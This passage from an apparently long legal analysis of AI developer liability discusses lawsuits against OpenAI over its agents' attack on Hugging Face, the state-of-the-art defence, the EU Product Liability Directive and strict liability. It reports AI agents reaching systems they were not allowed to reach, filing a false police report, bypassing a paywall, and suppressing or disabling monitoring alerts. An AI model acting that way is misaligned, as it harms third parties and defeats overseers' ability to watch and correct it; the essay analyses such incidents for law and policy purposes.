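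Bonta also relies on the number of incidents, alleging that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Agents allegedly gained access to foreign government databases of health information and, in another attack, to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), drawing on press coverage, reports that the company's spokesman said most cases were of low severity, with little or no impact. To settle this disagreement, a court would need to know how serious each incident was and when OpenAI discovered it, not just how many there were. If the company knew about twenty incidents in June, that would be strong evidence that it expected trouble in July. If it found all twenty by searching old records in August, they would be weaker evidence of what it knew and stronger evidence that it had monitored its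 agents poorly.

OpenAI also responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their models. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky defence on the merits. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company cannot escape liability merely because its competitors are equally careless, and a danger that the whole industry recognised is hard to call unforeseeable. However, reports that other labs made after July do not show what OpenAI should have known when it began the tests.

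### Penalties and orders instead of compensation

Hugging Face could sue for compensation for costs such as investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in California's suit, Bonta instead wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also wants civil penalties, which Headwaters Wire reports as $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

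The size of the penalties depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the state attributes to the agents in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, it would be $88 million. Neither figure measures the harm the attack did or might have done. Penalties of this kind cannot make a developer bear the full cost of the risks it creates, which is what the economic argument for liability requires.

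Suits by the state do have one advantage over claims for damages, because they can seek changes before a disaster. A near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have become a catastrophe, produces only a small claim for compensation. A developer that had to pay only for actual losses could have many cheap near misses before a disaster it could not afford. A court order to contain and monitor agents properly might be worth far more than the penalties. Bonta believes agents could get into the power grid and into medical and financial institutions. If a court agrees, the limited damage in July will be a weak argument against an order.

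The nuisance claim has a loose precedent in lead paint litigation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was hazardous. The companies had to pay towards removing the hazard, not to compensate poisoned children. If courts require the same kind of knowledge for AI developers, nuisance law will cover dangers a developer knew about, but possibly not those it only should have discovered. That may be why the state alleges at the start of its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly", although a negligence claim would not require that allegation.

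### The argument for stopping altogether

The four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, go much further in their lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the headline of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (Public Citizen, 2026), Public Citizen describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The plaintiffs make a single claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, and seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) but no money.

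The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first cite the developers' own view that the technology could be catastrophic. They then allege that developers do not fully understand their frontier models, that no reliable method exists for controlling them, and that the developers know this. They argue that the danger will grow because the models are becoming more capable. They conclude that a court must stop the developers because the developers have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

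The complaint lists several incidents besides the one in July as evidence that control is already failing. An agent tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, and another got into an Australian government healthcare database. One submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The plaintiffs also cite press reports of investigations into thousands of such events. The incidents vary widely, but in each one an agent did something its developer presumably did not want. The list therefore supports the claim about control better than the claim about catastrophe, since bypassing a paywall is far from causing a mass casualty event.

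It is harder to defend the conclusion that developers must stop because they do not understand their models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because long experience had shown its effects on patients. A developer might make the same argument for a model that it has tested extensively. The nonprofits' best answer is that agents may behave differently once they are more capable or have more freedom, so past experience is a poor guide. This is a good reason for caution about the next, stronger model, but a weaker reason to stop work on a system that has been widely used for a year without serious trouble.

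The two November lawsuits are also in tension. California argues that OpenAI could have developed its models safely but failed to use adequate safeguards, while the nonprofits argue that no adequate safeguards exist. If California is right, an order to improve testing and monitoring should be enough. If the nonprofits are right, the only precaution left is not to build the models, and a court would have to judge the decision to build them, which Weil expects courts to leave alone. The nonprofits' argument resembles the one about drivers who need glasses, except that on their view the safeguards are not yet available, so an order not to build the models might last indefinitely.

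The choice of law helps the plaintiffs in one respect, because courts traditionally grant injunctions where money would be an inadequate remedy, and no sum could make up for the worst disasters the complaint describes. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's own statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. But one test California courts use for unfair practices weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so the developers could point to AI's benefits in medicine, science and business. They could also ask why a judge in San Francisco, rather than a legislature, should decide whether five companies must stop their main line of research while everyone else continues.

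The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023, when it held that a medical association could count as a loss the staff time it had diverted to responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to argue the same about work they have done in response to dangerous AI. A plaintiff whose computers an agent had damaged would meet this requirement more easily, but would have less reason to ask a court to halt the whole enterprise.

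### Proving what a developer knew

Most of the evidence about what a developer knew is inside the company. A private claimant usually obtains it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. An attorney general can demand records before suing. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and wider monitoring of the industry. The state says OpenAI sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

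MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion. They said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI labs. The states' demand has a practical effect even if they never sue, because a company that destroys evidence once it expects litigation risks penalties, and a court may let jurors assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

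AI agents can leave a fuller record of an accident than a drifting barge or a burning wharf. METR could count the agents on the message board and form a view of what they were trying to do. With logs like these, a court could compare what the agents did with what the staff saw. Suppose agents contacted an outside computer three weeks before the attack. If an alert went off and an engineer dismissed it, a claimant has evidence that the company knew about the contact. If no alert went off, the claimant needs an expert to testify that a reasonable monitoring system would have raised one.

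The logs may also be incomplete because the agents themselves interfered with monitoring. Boone reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A claimant might then have no record of the behaviour a court needs to examine. It would be odd for the developer to benefit from that gap, and Rane's proposal to put the burden of proof on developers would prevent it.

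A company's policies can also serve as evidence against it. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework and did not provide it, the promise suggests that OpenAI considered such monitoring feasible and worthwhile, which is much of what a claimant has to show about a precaution. The failure to keep the promise also supports the allegation that the company misled the public. It does not by itself prove negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

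Public statements help a claimant more when they are specific. The nonprofits quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". They also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that things go very badly at roughly 25%. OpenAI's many warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks are much more damaging in this case because they concern the harm that occurred.

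Claimants also cite employees' statements. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in a case about a user's mental health crisis, quotes a warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and that the company compressed months of GPT-4o testing into one week. The researchers' warning is useful for persuading a jury but is weak proof of any particular danger. The alleged one-week schedule, if Lines can prove it, is better evidence, because an expert can say which tests would not fit into a week and what they would have found.

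Knowledge matters even more in the LASST lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST is suing under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. OpenAI might argue that the agents did this, not the company. LASST responds by citing section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

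That section removes an excuse, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it does not treat information an agent had as known to its developer. LASST therefore still has to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's own state of mind. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If OpenAI only missed the signs, this claim is much weaker than a negligence claim would be. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

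### Whether lawsuits discourage writing risks down

An engineer who writes "our monitoring would not catch an escape" may help the company fix the problem, but that sentence may later be the most important exhibit in a lawsuit. So a cautious executive might tell staff to raise such concerns by phone, or to send them to a lawyer first in the hope of keeping them confidential.

California's complaint gives developers some reason to think this way. Boone notes that, besides the disclosure about disabled monitoring, the state cites OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI published these findings itself and also seems to be the source of the figure of more than 80 incidents. A company that had looked less carefully or published less would have given the state less to quote. These disclosures came after July, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI knew before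 the attack, but they are better evidence that the danger continues, which matters to whether a court should order changes.

The incentive to stay silent has limits, partly because negligence law judges a developer by what it should have known. OpenAI's best evidence that it took reasonable care will be records of the risks it considered and what it did about each. Staff who cannot write about a problem will also find it hard to fix, particularly when several teams and thousands of agents are involved.

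The greatest loss would probably be in analysis, not raw data. Companies need logs to operate and debug a system of agents, and a court can order them to hand those logs over. But an engineer might never write the memo explaining that three minor incidents had a common cause and that a fourth could be serious, and such a memo may be what prevents a catastrophe. The risk is greatest when the warning signs are weak, because an engineer who is unsure whether there is a problem can easily justify saying nothing.

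Lawmakers could reduce it by protecting honest reports of near misses. Courts already do something similar with repairs. In California, a claimant generally can't use a company's repair after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, since it might otherwise put off the repair. A comparable rule for incident analysis would have to leave the underlying facts open to claimants, or a developer could make its logs unusable as evidence by attaching them to a report.

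### Whether a model is a product

In theory, product liability would leave a claimant with less to prove about what a developer knew. The best-known ruling on whether it applies to AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

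The court was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, and it assumed that the mother's allegations were true. Its decision does not bind state courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a trial. The ruling is therefore compatible with Ramakrishnan's finding that no state court had clearly resolved the question.

Florida is suing OpenAI on ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, and is also suing Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Unlike California, Florida wants damages as well as changes in conduct, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Courts may therefore decide whether a model is a product in cases about vulnerable teenagers, and later apply that decision to cases about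 a cyberattack or an epidemic.

Product liability would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because it depends on sale or distribution. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, refers to a model that OpenAI "released", but California's complaint describes agents running on experimental models in a research environment. A laboratory accident falls under negligence, or under strict liability if a court treats such testing as abnormally dangerous.

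If the model had been on the market, the claimant would still need to show a defect. Commentary in the National Law Review explains that developers may resist the usual analysis because a particular output cannot be traced to a particular piece of programming, so it is hard to say which part of the design was faulty or what a better one would have looked like. This is a real difficulty for a claimant who objects to how the model was trained, but less so for one who says the product should have had an age check, a limit on what agents could reach, or a monitor that stopped them. A judge can compare a product that has such a feature with one that doesn't, without knowing how either model works.

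The distinction in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas it conveys could matter a great deal in a catastrophe. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers would struggle to describe the attack as an expression of ideas, because the harm came from the agent's actions. But if a model explained to a terrorist how to grow a virus, the harm would come through the content of its answer, and the developer could argue that the claim is about information and so falls outside product liability. The victims would have to reply that they are suing over the lack of a safeguard that, in a reasonable design, would have kept the model from giving that answer.

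## Liability for risks nobody could have discovered

Victims cannot recover damages for negligence if no reasonable enquiry would have revealed the danger. For example, millions of copies of a thoroughly tested model might together shut down a power grid unexpectedly. If hospital patients died in the blackout, their families would need a rule that does not depend on what the developer should have known. That rule might be product liability, if a court treats the model as a product, or the strict liability that courts impose for abnormally dangerous activities.

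### The state-of-the-art defence

A developer facing a product liability claim would raise the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger given what was known at the time. American courts have disagreed about whether to allow this defence.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), New Jersey's highest court rejected asbestos manufacturers' defence that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold their products. Workers who had handled the products, some of them since the 1930s, and the families of workers who had died complained that the products had carried no warning. The manufacturers answered that until the 1960s doctors had thought asbestos dangerous only in textile mills, where the air held far more dust. The evidence in *Borel* suggests otherwise, but the court struck out the defence even assuming that the manufacturers were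 right about the history.

The judges used a test proposed by the law professor John Wade. A court assumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger, whether or not it could have known, and asks whether selling the product would then have been reasonable. A developer that knew its model would shut down the grid could not reasonably have released it, so under this test it would have to pay. Manufacturers do not always have to pay, because a product's benefits can outweigh even a known danger. But they nearly always lose when the complaint is about a missing warning, since a warning costs almost nothing. The judges left open whether to allow the defence when the complaint is about a missing safety device. The families' claim would be closer to a complaint of that kind, because no label on a model would have protected patients who never used it.

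The judges also gave practical reasons. The price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes, so that everyone who makes and buys it shares that cost instead of a few sick workers bearing it. Liability would encourage research, because what anyone can discover at a given time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on it. Trials would also be simpler, because neither side would need historians of science to argue about what anyone could have discovered in a particular year.

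An industry that neglected safety research could later say, truthfully, that nobody had known of the risk. This concern is stronger for AI than for asbestos, because independent doctors could examine asbestos workers, but outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its *Beshada* ruling two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had treated her with the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child in the early 1960s. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect when it wrote its literature for doctors. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. It wrote that warning of a possible unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court left *Beshada* in force but confined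 it to its own circumstances.

They also made the defence hard to use. The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, and the court assumes it has an expert's knowledge of its field. Available information can include complaints from doctors or consumers as well as published research. A manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale must take reasonable steps to warn the people who bought the product. Feldman won a new trial because the company kept selling Declomycin without a warning for a year after writing to the Food and Drug Administration, in November 1962, that drugs of this type could discolour children's teeth.

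The evidence about Declomycin shows how easily an unproven danger can be mistaken for an unknowable one. The first relevant article, about mice, appeared in 1956. By 1960 there were reports about children, but those children had cystic fibrosis and had taken massive doses. The company's expert thought only controlled studies could settle the question. An AI case would probably produce a similar record, perhaps an odd result in a small experiment and some messages from puzzled users. Under *Feldman*, the developer would have to show that these gave it no reason to act, and it would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

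California allowed the defence for a different reason. Women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, alleged that it had injured them before birth. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California accepted that most of the usual arguments for strict liability applied to drugs, but rejected strict liability for them because fear of liability might keep useful drugs off the market or make them unaffordable. The price of one childhood vaccine rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. Lawsuits over the vaccine rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985.

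These figures show that litigation is expensive but not how much strict liability would add, because, as the judges conceded, almost every state already judged drug manufacturers by something like negligence when the price rose. The judges also admitted that it seemed unjust to protect the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as fully as the makers of penicillin, but they saw no way to distinguish the two in court without discouraging the development of both.

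A frontier developer could make a similar argument about its models, some of which may prove beneficial, as penicillin did. The judges in *Brown* contrasted drugs with lawnmowers and perfume, but a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly on either side, since it can help to design a drug or advertise a perfume. The distinction no longer matters for warnings in California, because the state's Supreme Court later applied the same rule to manufacturers of all products.

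Most states agree with California. Massachusetts gave up its own version of the *Beshada* rule in 1998, in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a silicone breast implant case. In the opinion, reproduced by Justia, the judges counted their state among a "distinct minority" that still judged warnings with hindsight. Under the new rule, summarised in Casebriefs' *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a manufacturer need not warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. New Jersey also has a statute for design claims. According to New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, a manufacturer is not liable if no practical and feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without spoiling the product.

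The Massachusetts judges reasoned that the purpose of the law is to encourage conduct people are capable of, and that a manufacturer cannot warn of a risk that nobody could have known about. This is a good reason not to blame the manufacturer, but it does not rebut the reasoning in *Beshada*, where the judges asked only who should bear a loss that was nobody's fault.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it runs on the customer's own machine. Whether software is a product remains an open question in most American courts. Under the directive, injured people can claim whether they are customers or bystanders. They do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective, meaning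 that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that shut down the electricity supply would presumably be defective by this definition.

The developer could then try the EU's development-risk defence, which requires it to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Court of Justice explained this test in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), under an older directive with nearly the same wording. A British statute allowed the defence if a producer of similar goods could not be expected to have discovered the defect, and the European Commission objected that this let ordinary industry practice set the standard. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the statute. But it held that a producer is judged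 against the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever its competitors know, provided that the knowledge was accessible when the product went on sale. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, suggested that a European manufacturer might be excused for missing a study that a researcher in Manchuria published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

The accessibility of knowledge could matter a great deal for AI, because companies and governments often keep important findings secret. If only scientists with weapons clearance could have recognised that a model's answer would solve a foreign weapons programme's problem, the developer may well have the defence, because the scientists' knowledge was secret. The same applies if a competitor had discovered a danger and kept it secret.

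European law makes the defence harder to use because the directive counts knowledge that became available while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, not only what was known on the day of sale. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it arguably never gives up control. If so, it would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time up to the day of the blackout.

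The other difficulty comes from an English High Court decision, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time they had no test to identify infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. By that reasoning, a developer could not rely on the defence when its agents escape from a test environment, since everyone in the industry knows that agents can do so. The blackout case is harder, and depends on whether a court defines the danger broadly, as agents disrupting infrastructure, which researchers have discussed for years, or narrowly, as the particular interaction, which nobody had imagined.

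Member states can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the older directive, and countries that already have such rules may keep them. A country that wants a new exception must limit it to specific categories of products, show that it serves a public interest, and keep it proportionate. A government could plausibly argue that frontier AI models are such a category.

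The rules on evidence would give most claimants more practical help. Someone who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. These rules are quite close to what Rane proposes for the United States.

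But the directive covers only some of the losses in a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. The patients' families could recover under it, but the power company and the factories that stopped production would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The directive also does not cover a model that has never been put on the market or into service.

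### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts with dynamite is liable for the damage it causes even if nobody could have predicted where the rubble would land. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way, because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no amount of care will remove. A victim might then recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts the model or the customer who uses it.

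Many American courts decide which activities are abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The first is the degree of risk. AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems, and Porcaro counted at least four breaches from OpenAI's July tests. But the stolen data was fairly benign, and experts disagree about the chance of anything much worse. Courts have mostly classified activities as abnormally dangerous after people had seen the harm they could do, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The institute's commentary helps claimants because, under it, even a slight chance of harm is enough if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion.

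The likely size of the harm is the easiest factor to satisfy, at least for an epidemic or a blackout. Stolen data and lost money are less certain to qualify, because the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage. Porcaro thinks courts might extend the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack has physical effects.

Whether strict liability applies will depend largely on whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, because the leak had nothing to do with the nature of the chemical and careful maintenance of the car could have prevented it. OpenAI could argue the same about the Hugging Face attack. California says that the company failed to contain and monitor its agents properly, and if better monitoring would have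 stopped the attack, negligence law can deal with it. The four nonprofits' allegation that nobody knows how to control these models supports strict liability much better. If a claimant pleads both negligence and strict liability, the evidence for one will tend to undermine the other.

The activity must also be uncommon. Driving is dangerous, but courts do not apply strict liability to it because nearly everyone drives. In its later commentary, the institute treats sending electricity through wires as common even though few companies do it, because the wires are everywhere. Very few companies train frontier models, but a vast number of people use them, so a developer could argue that deployed models are now common in the same sense. The claimant would do better to define the activity narrowly, for instance as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off.

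Judges also ask whether the activity suits the place where it happens. They had reservoirs and explosives in mind, and blasting is more dangerous in a city than in a desert. A model on the internet isn't tied to one place, and its effects could occur anywhere. The nearest equivalent is whether the model runs on a machine with no outside connection or on one from which agents can reach a hospital's systems.

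Finally, they consider whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. This is the developer's best factor, since models find software flaws and help with medical research. It fits oddly in a strict liability rule, though, because a highly valuable activity should be able to pay for the damage it does. The institute dropped this factor, along with the one about place, from the *Restatement (Third)*, which requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

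A court applying these factors could reasonably decide either way about frontier AI in general. The case for liability is strongest for narrow activities with an obvious danger, and weakest for the ordinary deployment of a model that millions of people use without incident.

The word "foreseeable" in the newer test means that strict liability does not reach every unknown risk. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), an English case, a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent over many years. The solvent sank into the ground and contaminated a drinking-water borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery owed nothing, even under strict liability, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. Weil, too, would make developers pay only for foreseeable harms that arise from the dangerous nature of what they do.

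This rule would probably still cover the blackout, because researchers had foreseen that agents might disrupt infrastructure, even if no test could have revealed how. Victims of a kind of harm that nobody had imagined would bear their own losses under this rule, though not under the one in *Beshada*.

### The argument for not judging care

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes strict liability for "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control. He thinks the scenario is unlikely and wants a policy that makes sense whether or not he is right. Courts ask whether a driver was careful because people know what careful driving looks like. It is harder to say how carefully someone should use dynamite or keep a tiger, so the law makes that person pay for the harm regardless of how careful they were. Hanson argues that the law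 should treat self-improving AI the same way, since it is also hard to say how much care it requires.

The policy should also cost little if the danger turns out to be small, because developers pay only when harm occurs. But the vaccine prices in *Brown* are a reason to doubt this, because insurers charge for the lawsuits they fear, and people can sue over injuries that a product did not cause.

Lawyers generally justify strict liability by the danger that remains even when people take care. Hanson justifies it for dynamite by uncertainty about what care requires, though experts know a good deal about careful blasting. Both reasons apply to frontier AI, because experts disagree about what care requires and expect some danger to remain. Choi starts from the same uncertainty but recommends a standard of customary care instead of strict liability.

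In difficult technical fields such as surgery and aircraft design, expert witnesses help untrained jurors decide whether someone was careful enough. This works because the experts can refer to practices with a record of success. It could work for some AI accidents, such as one in which a company ignored an alarm, but probably not for the blackout. A compromise would be to keep the negligence standard but put the burden of proof on the developer, much as in *Feldman*. This would help victims who lack evidence, but not those injured by a danger that the developer can prove nobody could have discovered.

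Even under strict liability, a jury would still have to decide what caused the harm. If a terrorist used a model and two textbooks, the jury would have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the model's help. It would also have to decide whether the harm came from what makes frontier AI dangerous. A fraud would not meet that second test if the fraudster used the model only to correct the grammar in a letter, because an ordinary word processor can do the same.

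Weil makes a related argument in reply to Anthropic. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to the disaster. Anthropic also wrote that best practices in AI safety are still a subject of original research, which Weil thinks defeats the proposal. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a developer can follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone launch a biological attack. The responsible choice may be to wait until the practices improve, and a developer has a reason to wait if it must pay for the harm even when it followed best practices.

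Negligence law might cover some of these cases, because a court could find that the release itself was careless. Weil doubts that courts will consider this, and under strict liability they wouldn't need to. The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much testing a developer does. Hanson and Weil would add punitive damages for harms that could easily have been far worse.

### Who should bear a loss that is nobody's fault

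Some supporters of strict liability care less about incentives than about fairness. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes strict liability as moving risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues. On this view, people who expose others to danger for their own gain should pay for the resulting harm, even if they acted reasonably.

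The classic illustration is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case from 1910. A ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that casting off would have been foolish, but it still made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A developer that releases a model after every reasonable test is in a similar position if it benefits from the release but a hospital's patients are harmed. The comparison is imperfect because the crew knew the dock was being damaged, while the developer did not know about the risk.

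In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a principle of liability that does not depend on whether anyone could have known about the risk. Two motorists expose each other to about the same danger, so neither can complain if the other drives carefully. A pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger the pilot in return, and so should pay if the aircraft falls on a house. On this view, liability depends on whether the risk was one-sided. The risk from a frontier model clearly is, since the patients could not expose its developer to any comparable danger.

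The opposing view goes back at least to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that a loss should stay where it falls unless there is a good reason to move it. Holmes thought that making people pay for harm no prudent person could have foreseen is no fairer than making them insure their neighbours against lightning. Suppose that five companies release similar models with equal care and only one model causes a blackout. If developers are liable for unforeseeable harm, that model's developer pays for all the damage and the other four pay nothing.

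This is unfair, but insurance could spread the cost among the five, as it does among careful drivers. Leaving the loss with the patients is no less arbitrary. The judges in *Beshada* also quoted a challenge to the fault principle from the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a manufacturer that must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered should not pay for an equal danger that nobody could have discovered. Someone who believes in fault can consistently reply that it should pay for neither, but that would also abolish strict liability for the exploding soda bottle, and few people want that.

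Holmes also had in mind conduct that did not seem to threaten anyone. Frontier developers, by contrast, say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. They may be unable to predict the particular accident, but they knowingly expose other people to dangers they do not fully understand. The fairness argument for making them pay is therefore reasonably strong for harm to bystanders. It is weaker for harm to a business that connects an agent to its own payroll, since the business chose the risk, shares the benefits and could have negotiated who pays if something goes wrong.

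### Open models, small firms and customers

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it might not work, might limit open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The worry about open source mostly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor how people use them, fix a flaw in every copy or withdraw the model. It often earns nothing from downloads, so it cannot raise the price to cover the risk. A strictly liable developer might stop publishing weights, and the researchers and small companies that depend on such models would lose them.

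But the inability to withdraw a dangerous model is also a reason for more caution before publishing it. Exempting open-weight models would reward a company for giving up control of the systems that most need it. Lawmakers could instead apply strict liability only to the most capable models, which would not affect most open-weight releases. The European directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. That exemption suits a hobbyist's code, but a model capable of helping with a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a charity publishes it.

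Liability would also fail to cover some of the harm that open releases may do. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if someone uses its open-weight model, even with modest changes, to cause harm. But a release may help other companies catch up, and so lead the front-runners to rush out their next products. If one of those products causes a disaster, nobody could successfully sue the company that published the weights.

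Smaller firms raise a different objection, that strict liability could protect incumbents from competition, because a giant company can absorb a large judgment or pay a high insurance premium and a start-up may be unable to do either. But training a frontier model is so expensive that few small firms do it, and a rule that covers only frontier developers would spare the rest. Small firms that build on another company's model might even benefit, because victims could seek compensation from the model's developer. A small frontier developer would get no relief, but there seems to be little reason to give it weaker liability for imposing the same risk on the public.

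Strict liability threatens a developer's customers because the developer would worry about what every buyer does with its model. A hospital software company might connect the model to patients' records without proper checks, and the developer could have to pay for any resulting harm. The developer might prefer to sell the hospital software itself, so that it controls the checks and keeps the whole profit. Independent software companies would then compete with the supplier of their main component.

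Contracts can deal with part of this. The developer could require certain safeguards and make the software company reimburse it for accidents caused by ignoring them. If victims can sue either company, as Porcaro suggests, the software company has its own reason to be careful. These arrangements work only if the software company can pay, so developers may still favour large customers over small ones. Developers also already have many commercial reasons to enter their customers' markets, and nobody has shown how much strict liability would add to them.

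A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. It would still be liable for harm in countries with stricter ones, but Weil notes that victims may struggle to collect if it has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. The problem is greatest for companies that don't need American or European customers, staff and data centres, since a developer that wants these will find it hard to keep its assets out of reach.

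## How each liability rule changes the incentive to test

Testing costs money and may reveal problems, so a developer's willingness to test depends partly on who will pay for any harm the system causes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory.

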